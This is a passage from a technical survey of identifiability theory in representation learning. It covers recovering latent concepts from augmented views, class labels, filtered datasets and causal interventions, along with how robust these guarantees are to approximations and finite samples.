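| Image collection | Best method without pairs | Adaptive method with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 71 | 95 |
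| Cars 3D | 28 | 54 |
| dSprites | 30 | 48 |
| MPI 3D (robot arm) | 29 | 40 |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 33 | 34 |

Specifying which concept had changed generally improved the results on MPI 3D when only that concept had changed. When other concepts had changed too, a method that treated this incomplete information as complete did markedly worse. If two concepts always change together, every shared set contains both or neither, so intersecting these sets cannot separate them. Pairs taken before and after an intervention need a different theory if changing one concept also changes others that it affects.

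### Augmented views

A developer can also create pairs by altering an image, for example by cropping it or distorting its colours. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) divide the latent variables into content, which never changes between views, and style, which may change and can depend on content.

Their theorem for ordinary encoders assumes a smooth, invertible mixing function and a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere in latent space. Each style variable must have some chance of changing, including by small amounts. The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables, all between 0 and 1, and minimises

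E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two views. The entropy H is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over their range.

1. A perfect solution exists. Darmois's recipe, applied to the content variables alone, converts them into evenly spread outputs that are equal for both views.
2. Every optimal encoder must therefore give the two views equal outputs. If an output depended on style, some change of style would alter it, so the outputs depend only on content.
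3. The outputs must also be evenly spread. The proof shows that a smooth function of content can achieve this only if it is invertible, so the encoder keeps all the information about content.

This makes the content block-identifiable, meaning that the content variables are recovered as a group but can still be mixed with one another. Contrastive learning approximates this loss when it compares each image with many others.

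In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned block predicted content with an R² of at least 0.98. The R² for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. A high R² for style therefore doesn't prove that the encoder kept style, since content may predict it.

The data needs no labels, but the developer's choice of alterations determines what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common alterations on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object. The table shows how well the representation predicted each property. Guessing the object's class at random would score about 0.14.

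| Alteration | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With crops alone, the encoder learned the background's hue and almost nothing else. When colour distortion was added, it recovered class perfectly, so the crops had preserved the information about class. With crops alone, the encoder had apparently found an easy way to match the views and stopped short of the optimum. But colour distortion also discarded most of the information about the object's hue, which would be a problem if the user wanted to identify birds by colour.

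### Comparing classes

Class labels can also separate concepts if different classes involve different concepts. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove this without assuming a formula for the mixing function or the distributions. The annotator supplies only class labels, and training also recovers the table that links classes to concepts. A link means that the class affects the concept's distribution. Here is an example with three classes:

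| Concept | Amphibious car | Airliner | Flying boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel size | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wing span | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hull length | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The theorem requires the learned table to have no more links than the true table, which has six in this example. If a learned coordinate adds wing span to wheel size, the label "flying boat" also affects that coordinate through wing span. The coordinate's row then needs three links instead of two, which brings the table's total to seven.

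As with sparse tasks, mixing could go undetected if effects happened to cancel, so the theorem also requires each class to affect its concepts in sufficiently varied ways.

For any two classes, the theorem guarantees that the coordinates for concepts found in only one class don't depend on the other class's concepts. Comparing airliners with flying boats therefore separates wheel size from wing span and hull length. Comparing amphibious cars with airliners separates hull length from wheel size and wing span, and comparing amphibious cars with flying boats separates wing span from wheel size and hull length.

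Without the flying boats, hull length is still unique to amphibious cars and wing span to airliners, so the theorem still guarantees that both can be identified. But wheel size belongs to both remaining classes, so its coordinate can mix in the other two concepts without an extra link. Zheng and colleagues emphasise this partial guarantee because many earlier theorems guarantee nothing if their conditions fail for even one concept.

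To recover every concept that depends on the class, the theorem requires that, for each such concept, the classes that don't involve it together involve all the others. Lachapelle and colleagues impose the same condition on sparse tasks instead of classes. Three classes are enough in this example, whereas the iVAE theorem requires seven if the classes change both means and variances.

Concepts that always occur in the same classes remain mixed. If every class with wings also had a tail fin, the table would have identical rows for wing span and fin height, so mixing the two would add no links. In a test on photographs of faces, Zheng and colleagues found that skin, eyes and face shape all changed with a coordinate for age. Labelling mistakes can also remove useful differences. If annotators label some flying boats as airliners, the label "airliner" becomes informative about hull length, which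 adds a link to the table.

The model still assumes that concepts are independent within each class, which is as doubtful here as it was for the iVAE. The proof also takes derivatives with respect to the class labels. This makes direct sense if class membership can vary continuously, but most real labels are yes or no.

### Datasets filtered by concept

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) compares datasets to recover only the concepts a user cares about. It defines a basic concept as a direction a in latent space, whose value at a latent point z is aᵀz. For example, the latent points of all equally red pictures lie on one flat surface, called an affine subspace. An annotator filters a general dataset for particular values, such as "dark red" or "dark red and small". The paper models each of the annotator's judgements as the true value plus Gaussian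 noise.

Let r be redness and s be size, and suppose the noise has variance 1. By Bayes' rule, filtering for a redness of b multiplies the density by a factor proportional to exp(−(r − b)²/2). The table shows the change in log density for three filtered datasets, leaving out constants.

| Filter | Log density, minus that of the general dataset |
|---|---|
| r near 1 | r − r²/2 |
| s near 1 | s − s²/2 |
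| r near 2 and s near 3 | 2r − r²/2 + 3s − s²/2 |

The general dataset's distribution cancels, so the concepts can be correlated in any way, as long as their joint distribution has a density. The first row shows how far r is from 1, but not in which direction, and the second does the same for s. Subtracting the first two rows from the third leaves r + 2s, which provides the missing information about direction.

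Identifying n linearly independent concepts typically requires n + 1 filtered datasets plus the unfiltered one. The theorem guarantees that the learner can then recover the concepts' values up to order, scale and shift, however many other latent variables there are. For example, five concepts require about seven datasets, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. The learner doesn't have to know which concepts each filter used.

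Two concepts can't be separated if the filters always use them together. If every filter selected for both redness and size, each log density would contain r² + s², which doesn't change when (r, s) is rotated, so a rotated model could fit the data by changing the target values. The noise term allows for random misjudgements but not systematic ones. If annotators tend to mistake dim objects for dark red ones, the filter depends partly on brightness, and the concept the model learns may too.

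In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latent variables, Rajendran and colleagues obtained R² scores of 0.94 to 0.99 and MCC scores of 0.86 to 0.98. They also applied the idea to the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA, using pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. Averaging the differences between the paired representations should cancel unrelated concepts and leave a direction for truthfulness. Moving the model's activity along such directions, weighted by each question's similarity to the training examples, raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 29.5%. An existing method using a plain average reached 28.8%. Both methods assume that the model already represents truth linearly, so the improvement doesn't test the identifiability theorem.

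## What can be recovered when the concepts cause one another?

Many concepts affect one another. In a room with an automatic lamp, brighter daylight makes the lamp dim, so lowering the blinds changes both daylight and lamplight. Most theorems for nonlinear ICA exclude this case because they require the latent variables to be independent, at least within each class.

Causal representation learning replaces the assumption that the latent variables are independent with a causal model of them. The model has a graph with no loops, in which arrows run from each latent variable to those it directly affects. Each latent variable also has a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and independent noise. The learner sees only the observations that the mixing function produces from the latent variables, not the variables themselves or the graph.

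An intervention changes the mechanism of one latent variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its causes, as when a random dial sets the lamp regardless of daylight. A soft intervention can leave some dependence, as when a technician makes the lamp respond half as strongly to daylight. An environment is a dataset collected under one set of mechanisms, and passive data are data collected without any intervention.

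### Why passive data can't reveal the arrows

An example from Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, fits the automatic lamp. Let z₁ be daylight and z₂ lamplight, both as deviations from their averages:

z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = −z₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Two instruments record x₁ = 2z₁ − 2z₂ and x₂ = −z₁ + 2z₂.

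A rival model replaces lamplight with z₂′ = z₁ + z₂, the lamp's deviation from its programmed setting. Since z₂′ = ε₂, this model's two variables are independent and its graph has no arrow. Its mixing function, x₁ = 4z₁ − 2z₂′ and x₂ = −3z₁ + 2z₂′, produces exactly the same recordings.

In any latent causal model, the noise terms can serve as the latent variables, and the mixing function can include the causal relations between the concepts. If the noise is non-Gaussian and all the relations are linear, linear ICA recovers the noise terms, so here it would find the lamp's deviation instead of its brightness.

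Interventions can distinguish the two models. The table shows the variances and covariance of the recordings in three environments.

| Environment | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ | Covariance | Does the rival fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 20 | 13 | −16 | Yes |
| Blinds halve the variation in daylight | 8 | 6.25 | −7 | Yes |
| A random dial sets the lamp, with variance 1 | 8 | 5 | −6 | No |

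For the rival to fit the data in the third environment, one of its two variables would have to change. If only z₂′ changes, the variance of x₁ stays at 16 or more, but in the data it is 8. If only z₁ changes, a variance of 8 implies a covariance of −7 instead of −6.

The three environments together determine both latent variables and the arrow:

1. The blinds don't affect the lamp's mechanism, so its contribution cancels when we subtract the passive log density from the one with blinds. This leaves −1.5z₁² plus a constant, which reveals daylight up to sign and scale.
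2. With the random dial, lamplight is independent of daylight. Only one weighted sum of the recordings, up to scale, is uncorrelated with daylight in this environment, and that sum is lamplight.
3. The blinds change the distribution of lamplight, but the dial doesn't change the distribution of daylight. The arrow therefore goes from daylight to lamplight.

The learner does not need to know in advance which variable each intervention targeted. If the target has no causes, the difference in log density contains a single square. For the dial, the difference contains two squares, (z₁ + z₂)²/2 − z₂²/2, because the lamp depended on daylight before the intervention.

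Squires and colleagues extend this to d latent variables with linear mechanisms and linear mixing. Their method starts with the variables that have no causes and works down the graph. Passive data and one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the graph and the variables, with the variables recovered up to order and scale. In the worst case, d interventions are needed, whereas d − 1 would be enough to find the arrows if the variables were observed directly.

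*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) proves that one perfect intervention per latent variable is also enough to identify the model's parameters when there are more latent variables than observed ones. The latent values behind a single observation remain uncertain, because linear mixing isn't invertible in that case.

### Nonlinear mixing

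The cancellation in step 1 also works when the mixing is nonlinear. If two environments share a mixing function, its Jacobian cancels when we subtract their log densities, as in time-contrastive learning. The difference then involves only the target of the intervention and its direct causes.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) uses this to extend the guarantee to any smooth, invertible mixing function. It still assumes that the latent variables have linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise. It also shows that the interventions must leave some randomness, because fixing each variable at a single value isn't enough to guarantee even linear identifiability.

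The algorithm trains classifiers to distinguish data from each intervention from data collected without intervention. Each classifier's last layer has the form that the theory predicts for the difference in log density between the two. With five latent variables and 100 observed ones, the MCC was 0.99, compared with 0.59 for a standard variational autoencoder. On pictures of ten balls whose 20 coordinates affected one another, the MCC was 0.89, compared with 0.22 for the autoencoder.

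Training was less reliable when interventions changed only the variances and not the means. On linearly mixed data from such interventions, the method reached an MCC of 0.90 with a linear encoder but only 0.05 with a neural network. The theorem covers this case, so Buchholz and colleagues attribute the neural network's failure to training that didn't find the best solution.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* drops the assumption of linear mechanisms. Its main theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each latent variable. Suppose one random dial gives lamplight, z₂, a mean of 0 and another gives it a mean of 1, both with variance 1. Daylight has the same distribution in both environments, so the difference in log density is z₂ − 1/2, which determines lamplight however complicated the mixing function is. In general, the ratio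 of the two densities must always rise or always fall as the variable increases.

The learner must know which two datasets share a target, but need not know what that target is. This is still a strong requirement, because *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the order of the variables. With only two latent variables, passive data and one perfect intervention on each are enough, and the learner doesn't need to know which datasets share a target. This result assumes that no model that assigns the interventions to the wrong variables fits the data by coincidence.

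The latent variables can be recovered only up to their order and a one-variable function of each, even with more interventions. A user therefore can't predict by how many units the lamp will dim. But the strength of one variable's influence on another is the same in all the equivalent models, when measured by how much the joint distribution changes if the arrow between them is cut.

### Observations before and after an intervention

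Suppose a camera photographs the room just before and just after the blinds come down. Both daylight and lamplight change, so the earlier theorem for pairs with unchanged concepts doesn't apply. But the lamp deviates from its programmed setting by the same amount in both photographs, because the intervention didn't affect its noise term.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer et al., 2022) proves that pairs of observations from before and after an intervention are enough to recover the causal graph and the latent variables, up to the order of the variables and an invertible function of each one. The pairs must include perfect interventions on every latent variable, but the target of each intervention can be unknown. The mixing function and the causal mechanisms can be nonlinear.

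The proof has two main steps. First, the possible before-and-after pairs form a different surface for each target, so two models that fit the data must group the pairs by target in the same way. Second, a perfect intervention gives its target a new value independent of everything before it. The matching learned coordinate must have the same property, which is possible only if it depends on that target alone.

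Training a model with an explicit graph proved difficult, because the graph and the variables are each hard to learn without the other. Brehmer and colleagues therefore first train a network to recover the noise terms, and then infer the graph.

Such pairs are hard to obtain in many fields. For example, most methods for sequencing a single cell destroy it, so they cannot measure the same cell before and after a treatment. Squires and colleagues consider separate, unpaired datasets more realistic for biology.

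### Why soft interventions usually reveal less

Suppose the technician makes the lamp respond half as strongly, so z₂ = −z₁/2 + ε₂. The rival without an arrow now fails, because z₂′ = z₁ + z₂ = z₁/2 + ε₂ depends on daylight. But another variable, z₂″ = z₂ + 2z₁, explains the data as well as lamplight does. It equals z₁ + ε₂ before the change and 1.5z₁ + ε₂ afterwards, which looks like a soft intervention that strengthened an existing arrow.

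The random dial rules out z₂″. A perfect intervention must make its target independent of daylight, but z₂″ would still contain 2z₁.

The technician could instead make the lamp flicker more without changing its response to daylight. This changes only the variance of ε₂, so even the rival without an arrow fits. Buchholz and colleagues show that if every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has causes, any causal graph fits the data.

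If the soft interventions also change how a variable responds to its causes, Buchholz and colleagues' theorems guarantee linear identifiability and that the data determine which variables are upstream of which, but not which effects are direct. Suppose daylight affects lamplight and lamplight affects electricity use. The data can't show whether daylight also affects electricity use directly, because replacing lamplight with z₂″ would add an arrow from daylight to electricity use.

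Soft interventions are common in practice. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity without fully removing the influence of the gene's usual regulators.

### Environments with several changes at once

Real environments, such as different hospitals, may differ in several mechanisms. Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions, several simultaneous changes and unknown targets. They assume that each latent variable is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, and recover the full graph under any smooth, invertible mixing function.

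The proof finds variables that do not cause any of the others. Such a variable z appears in the log density only through the term −(z − f(causes))²/(2σ²), whose second derivative with respect to z is constant. This constant derivative helps to identify z, and the argument then continues with the remaining variables.

Each latent variable can still be mixed with its "surrounding parents", which are direct causes of the variable that also directly affect everything it affects. In the original example, daylight counts as a surrounding parent of lamplight because lamplight affects nothing, so the two can remain mixed. If lamplight also affects electricity use but daylight doesn't affect it directly, the theorem separates lamplight from daylight, because mixing them would require an extra arrow from daylight to electricity use.

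The environments must also vary a great deal. For two latent variables joined by one arrow, the theorem requires at least eight environments, compared with three for the perfect interventions in the lamp example. The theorem also excludes linear mechanisms, because it requires the third derivatives of the log density to vary between environments, and these are all zero in a linear Gaussian model.

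*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) covers linear mechanisms and linear mixing instead. It assumes that at most one noise term is Gaussian and that the strength of each arrow varies enough between environments. With at least d environments, its method recovers the full graph and the latent variables, again up to mixing with surrounding parents. Unlike an earlier method, it allows the noise distributions to differ between environments, as they might if laboratories use different equipment.

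The table compares the main theorems. "Smooth" mixing functions are also invertible.

| Source | Latent model | Mixing | Data | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Passive data; one perfect intervention per variable | Variables up to order and scale; full graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Smooth | Passive data; one perfect intervention per variable | Variables up to order and scale; full graph |
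| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Smooth | Passive data; one soft intervention per variable that changes more than the noise | Variables up to a linear map; which are upstream of which |
| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | May be nonlinear | Smooth | Known pairs of perfect interventions on each variable | Variables up to order and one-variable functions; full graph |
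| Brehmer and colleagues | May be nonlinear | Smooth | Observations before and after perfect interventions | Variables up to order and one-variable functions; full graph |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, Gaussian noise | Smooth | Many varied environments | Variables up to mixing with surrounding parents; full graph |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Linear | At least d varied environments | Variables up to mixing with surrounding parents; full graph |

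Some researchers aim to recover only the graph. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough to recover it, even if the number of hidden variables is unknown.

### Labels as markers of the environment

A label can record which environment an observation came from, such as "blinds lowered" or "random dial". In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026), the label also specifies which latent variables an action targeted. The action can change the latent variables but not how the instruments measure them. The paper uses this structure, shared across environments, to estimate latent values from noisy, finite data, but it assumes that the causal graph is already known.

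Tags that annotators give to finished observations, such as "bright" or "dark" for photographs of the room, usually don't mark environments. The same mechanisms produce both classes, so the theorems for single interventions don't apply.

Such tags could still help at an earlier stage. According to *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023), multi-task training can recover the latent variables up to a linear map, and causal methods for linear mixing can then separate them. In the lamp example, a developer could train an encoder on labelled tasks and then apply it to data from the three environments. This works only if the encoder gives the same linear mixture in every environment, including under conditions that are rare in its training data.

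### Naming the recovered variables

Even when the concepts have been completely separated, a user doesn't know which learned coordinate represents lamplight or how its scale relates to brightness. A few examples labelled with the true concepts can supply this information. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) calculates how many examples are enough.

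They fit a regression that predicts each concept from all the learned coordinates, with a penalty that favours using only one coordinate. An algorithm then finds the best one-to-one matching between concepts and coordinates. The estimated weights have an error of at most E if the number of labelled examples n satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E².

Here d is the number of concepts, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The number of terms that describe the relation between a concept and its coordinate is p, with p = 1 for a straight line. The constant c is larger when the coordinates may be more strongly correlated. For a correct matching, E can be at most half the size of the true weights.

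Suppose the relations are linear, the noise is a tenth as large as the variation in each concept, and no correlation exceeds 0.036. The formula then gives about 2,500 labelled examples for a 95% chance of matching all of ten concepts correctly, and about 4,500 for 1,000 concepts. The number of examples grows slowly with the number of concepts, d, because d appears only inside a logarithm.

The theorem requires correlations below about 0.07, which is a severe restriction when the concepts cause one another. But in simulations, the method worked with much stronger correlations and often needed far fewer labels than the formula gives. The table shows the share of variables that the straight-line version matched incorrectly. DMS-VAE and CITRIS-VAE are autoencoders designed for causal data.

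| Data and encoder | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Computer-generated images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computer-generated images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A correct match doesn't guarantee that the coordinate represents the concept well. With 10,000 labelled examples, the iVAE had no matching errors on the time series, but its coordinates predicted the matching concepts with an average R² of only 0.28, compared with 0.77 for DMS-VAE. Matching with labels can find the best coordinate for a concept, but it doesn't separate concepts that the encoder left mixed.

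### What makes a representation causal?

All these theorems describe interventions in a mathematical model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that a model makes no testable causal predictions until someone specifies which real-world actions count as which interventions.

The paper illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on A. If she accepts an action as the right intervention only when the result matches her prediction, no experiment can prove her wrong.

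Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. It follows from four requirements that each seem reasonable:

- An action that has the same effect as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
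- An action that creates dependencies the graph doesn't allow isn't an intervention.

Together, these requirements imply that every causal model that fits the passive data also passes every test of its interventions.

One solution is to count only perfect interventions. Some results then contradict the model, because no perfect intervention could have produced them. But this rule can also lead us to reject a good model if an action cuts one variable off from its causes and only partly changes the mechanism of another.

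The choice of concept depends partly on what the developer assumes about the available actions. In the lamp example, suppose the only actions are lowering the blinds and making the lamp flicker more. If the developer assumes that both are perfect interventions, the data support the model without an arrow, and the second concept is the lamp's deviation from its programmed setting. If the developer allows soft interventions, the second concept could also be lamplight.

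One could reply that recovering the variables requires less than a full causal interpretation. In their paper on the invariance principle, Yao, Rancati and colleagues argue that many of these methods work by finding what stays the same across datasets, and that these invariances need not be causal. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, similarly describe many causal methods as ordinary training plus a constraint that certain properties of the representation stay the same. In the example with two dials, the proof requires only that the two environments differ in the distribution of one independent variable, so someone could accept that lamplight is identifiable without accepting any prediction about new actions.

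The choice of invariance can depend on causal assumptions. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider predicting a diagnosis from data collected at several hospitals. If the disease causes the symptoms, the representation should have the same distribution at every hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. If the measured features cause the disease, patients with the same representation should have the same risk at every hospital. Imposing the wrong requirement can make the network discard useful information.

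Behnam and Wang's method therefore tries three kinds of invariance and favours the one the network can satisfy while still predicting well. Its guarantee assumes that one of three causal structures is correct and that the hospitals differ enough to distinguish them.

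## What is left of a guarantee when its assumptions hold only roughly?

Almost every theorem so far describes a model that fits infinite data perfectly, in a world that meets the assumptions exactly. In practice, neither condition holds. Some departures from these conditions reduce accuracy in line with their size, but others, however small, can leave the representation far from the right one. For example, a classifier's loss can come arbitrarily close to its minimum while its representation stays wrong.

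### Nearly equal predictions

If two classifiers make exactly the same predictions and the classes are varied enough, their representations differ only by a linear map. The proof uses the log ratios between class probabilities and gives a ratio between two very unlikely classes as much weight as any other. Such ratios barely affect the training loss. A classifier's cross-entropy loss exceeds the minimum by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true label probabilities p and the predicted ones p′. This is the average of log(p/p′) when labels follow p, so very unlikely classes get little weight.

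Suppose one network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.99 for "truck", 0.009 for "car" and 0.001 for "ship", while another swaps the last two numbers. The KL divergence between them is 0.018. If both networks become more confident, with probabilities of 0.99999, 0.000009 and 0.000001, the divergence falls to 0.000018. But the log ratio of "car" to "ship" is still 2.2 in one network and −2.2 in the other.

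Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, turn this weakness into a theorem. Their construction is easiest to picture with two-dimensional representations:

1. In the first network, each class has a weight vector of length ρ, and the vectors point in different directions around a circle. The images of each class form a cluster near their own vector.
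2. The second network arranges the classes around the circle in a different order. Each cluster moves with its vector, so every image keeps the same angle to the vector of its own class.
3. For a suitable reordering, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.
4. As ρ grows, both networks become certain of the same class for every image. The KL divergence between them approaches zero, but the representations don't move.

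The table shows a simulated pair. Mean canonical correlation is 1 when an invertible linear map relates two representations and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Length of the weight vectors, ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same construction works for any dataset in which each input has a single label, as in most photograph collections. Both networks can then reach a loss arbitrarily close to zero. This also limits the theorem about classes that form clusters on a sphere, since a nearly optimal loss doesn't imply that the representation is nearly linear in the latent variables.

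### Matching the log ratios

A measure that gives unlikely classes their full weight does control the representation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses the logits, the scores a network computes before the softmax, shifted to average zero for each input. The squared logit distance between two networks is the average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² over inputs x, where u and u′ are their shifted logits. In the truck example, it is 9.7 for both pairs of networks, however confident they are.

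If the representations have m coordinates and the squared logit distance is D, the theorem says that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D/(mμ).

Here μ is the smallest variance of the first network's logits along any of the m directions in which they vary. With ten coordinates, D = 1 and μ = 1, the correlation is at least 0.9. If μ is 0.1 and the other values are unchanged, the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

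A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if every class always has a probability of at least some τ. Even then, the distance can be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

The distinction matters in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. The table compares students trained to match the teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence, with students trained to match its logits.

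| Data | Student matches | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 7 classes | Probabilities | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Simulated, 7 classes | Logits | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Probabilities | 0.480 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Logits | 0.493 | 0.76 |

In a third test, on pictures of birds, the teacher's representation encoded attributes such as crest colour linearly. Linear probes on students trained to match the teacher's probabilities identified these attributes barely better than guessing. Probes on one type of student trained to match logits came within 17 percentage points of probes on the teacher. Part of this advantage may come from easier training, because the students trained to match logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence on the simulated data and the birds.

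Developers can use the logit distance only when they have a teacher model to copy, because with ordinary labelled data no one knows the true log ratios that the model would have to match.

### Mixing functions that nearly preserve distances

Other guarantees depend on the shape of the function that turns latent variables into observations. Nelson and colleagues study networks whose decoder multiplies the distance between nearby points by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. When L = 0, the decoder is a local isometry. If two such networks produce the same outputs, their theorem says that a rotation, reflection and shift will match their representations with an error of at most

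c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two points in the representation, and c depends only on the number of coordinates.

1. To get from one representation to the other, apply the first decoder and then the inverse of the second. This changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², which equals 1 + 2L + L².
2. The distance between any two points therefore changes by at most (2L + L²)Δ.
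3. By a theorem in geometry, any map that changes distances by at most ηΔ stays within c√η Δ of an exact isometry. In a space with a fixed number of dimensions, an exact isometry can only rotate, reflect and shift.

The square root magnifies small distortions. The last column uses the value for three coordinates, c ≈ 18.8.

| L | √(2L + L²) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.08Δ |
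| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.8Δ |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7Δ |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 8.6Δ |

An error bound larger than Δ is useless, so with three coordinates the theorem is useful only when L is below about 0.0014. The bound describes the worst case, so real networks can agree much more closely than it guarantees, and the networks that Nelson and colleagues tested did.

Nelson and colleagues extend the result from agreement between networks to recovery of the true latent variables by assuming that the true mixing function also nearly preserves distances, that the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the network reconstructs every observation perfectly. The first assumption holds only loosely even for simple pictures. Suppose each picture shows a white square that varies in position and size. Moving the square sideways by one pixel changes twice as many pixels if the square is twice as tall,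 so the distance between the pictures before and after the move is √2 times as large. L is then at least 0.19, whatever units are chosen. The theorem technically covers such pictures, but its error bound would exceed Δ.

*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* averages the distortion over the latent space instead of taking the worst case. If Θ is this average, which is zero for a local isometry, then for independent non-Gaussian latent variables

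MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²

when Θ is small enough. Halving the distortion therefore cuts the possible loss of MCC to a quarter. The constant C doesn't depend on the mixing function, but its size is unknown, so the theorem shows how fast recovery improves without guaranteeing a particular score.

The proof has two parts. The first uses a result from the theory of elastic materials. If every small piece of a solid nearly keeps its shape, the whole solid moves nearly as one rigid body. Similarly, if the true mixing function and the learned one both nearly preserve distances everywhere, the map between their latent spaces is close to a single rotation. The second part shows that linear ICA tolerates a small nonlinear term. If x = Az + ηh(z), where h is nonlinear and η is small, MCC falls by an amount proportional to η². Similarly, adding an unrelated error a tenth as large as a variable lowers its correlation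 with the original only to 0.995.

ICA tolerates less nonlinearity when the latent variables are nearly Gaussian. For a method based on kurtosis, the error in each recovered direction is roughly proportional to η divided by the size of the excess kurtosis. The same nonlinearity could therefore cause about 20 times as much error for a variable with an excess kurtosis of −0.1 as for one with −2.

These results still assume exact independence. Most ICA methods force the learned coordinates to be uncorrelated. If two latent variables have a correlation of r, a short calculation shows that the MCC for these methods can't exceed (√(1 + r) + √(1 − r))/2. This limit is 0.999 for r = 0.1, 0.97 for r = 0.5 and 0.85 for r = 0.9. The actual score may be lower, because ICA won't necessarily choose the best rotation.

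### Guarantees that break

Local isometries are a narrow class, so a function can be measurably far from all of them. Piecewise affine functions can come arbitrarily close to a false solution, so the earlier theorem for piecewise affine mixing does not rule out false solutions when the mixing is only approximately piecewise affine. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* calls such results brittle and gives polynomial mixing as another example.

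The piecewise affine theorem's other assumption, that the latent variables follow a Gaussian mixture, is just as fragile. If their density is only nearly a Gaussian mixture, its values in one region imply almost nothing about its values elsewhere, and the proof fails.

*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* describes an experiment in which training moved a model away from the correct solution. The latent variables were two independent Gaussians. The mixing function was a piecewise affine approximation of a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre, so the observations had almost the same distribution as the latent variables. In theory, the data determined this mixing function up to a linear map. The researchers started a variational autoencoder at the true solution, but during training it drifted to a plain rotation of the observations. The true solution fit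 the data only slightly better, which was not enough to outweigh the method's bias toward simple functions.

### Finite samples

Even when every assumption holds, a finite dataset gives only noisy estimates of the features that identify the latent variables. In linear ICA with two sources that have the same small excess kurtosis k, the excess kurtosis is k in the direction of either source and k/2 halfway between them, so a method based on kurtosis has to detect a difference of k/2. With n samples of a nearly Gaussian variable, the estimated kurtosis has a standard error of about √(24/n). Reducing this error to k/2 takes about 9,600 samples for k = 0.1 and 960,000 for k = 0.01.

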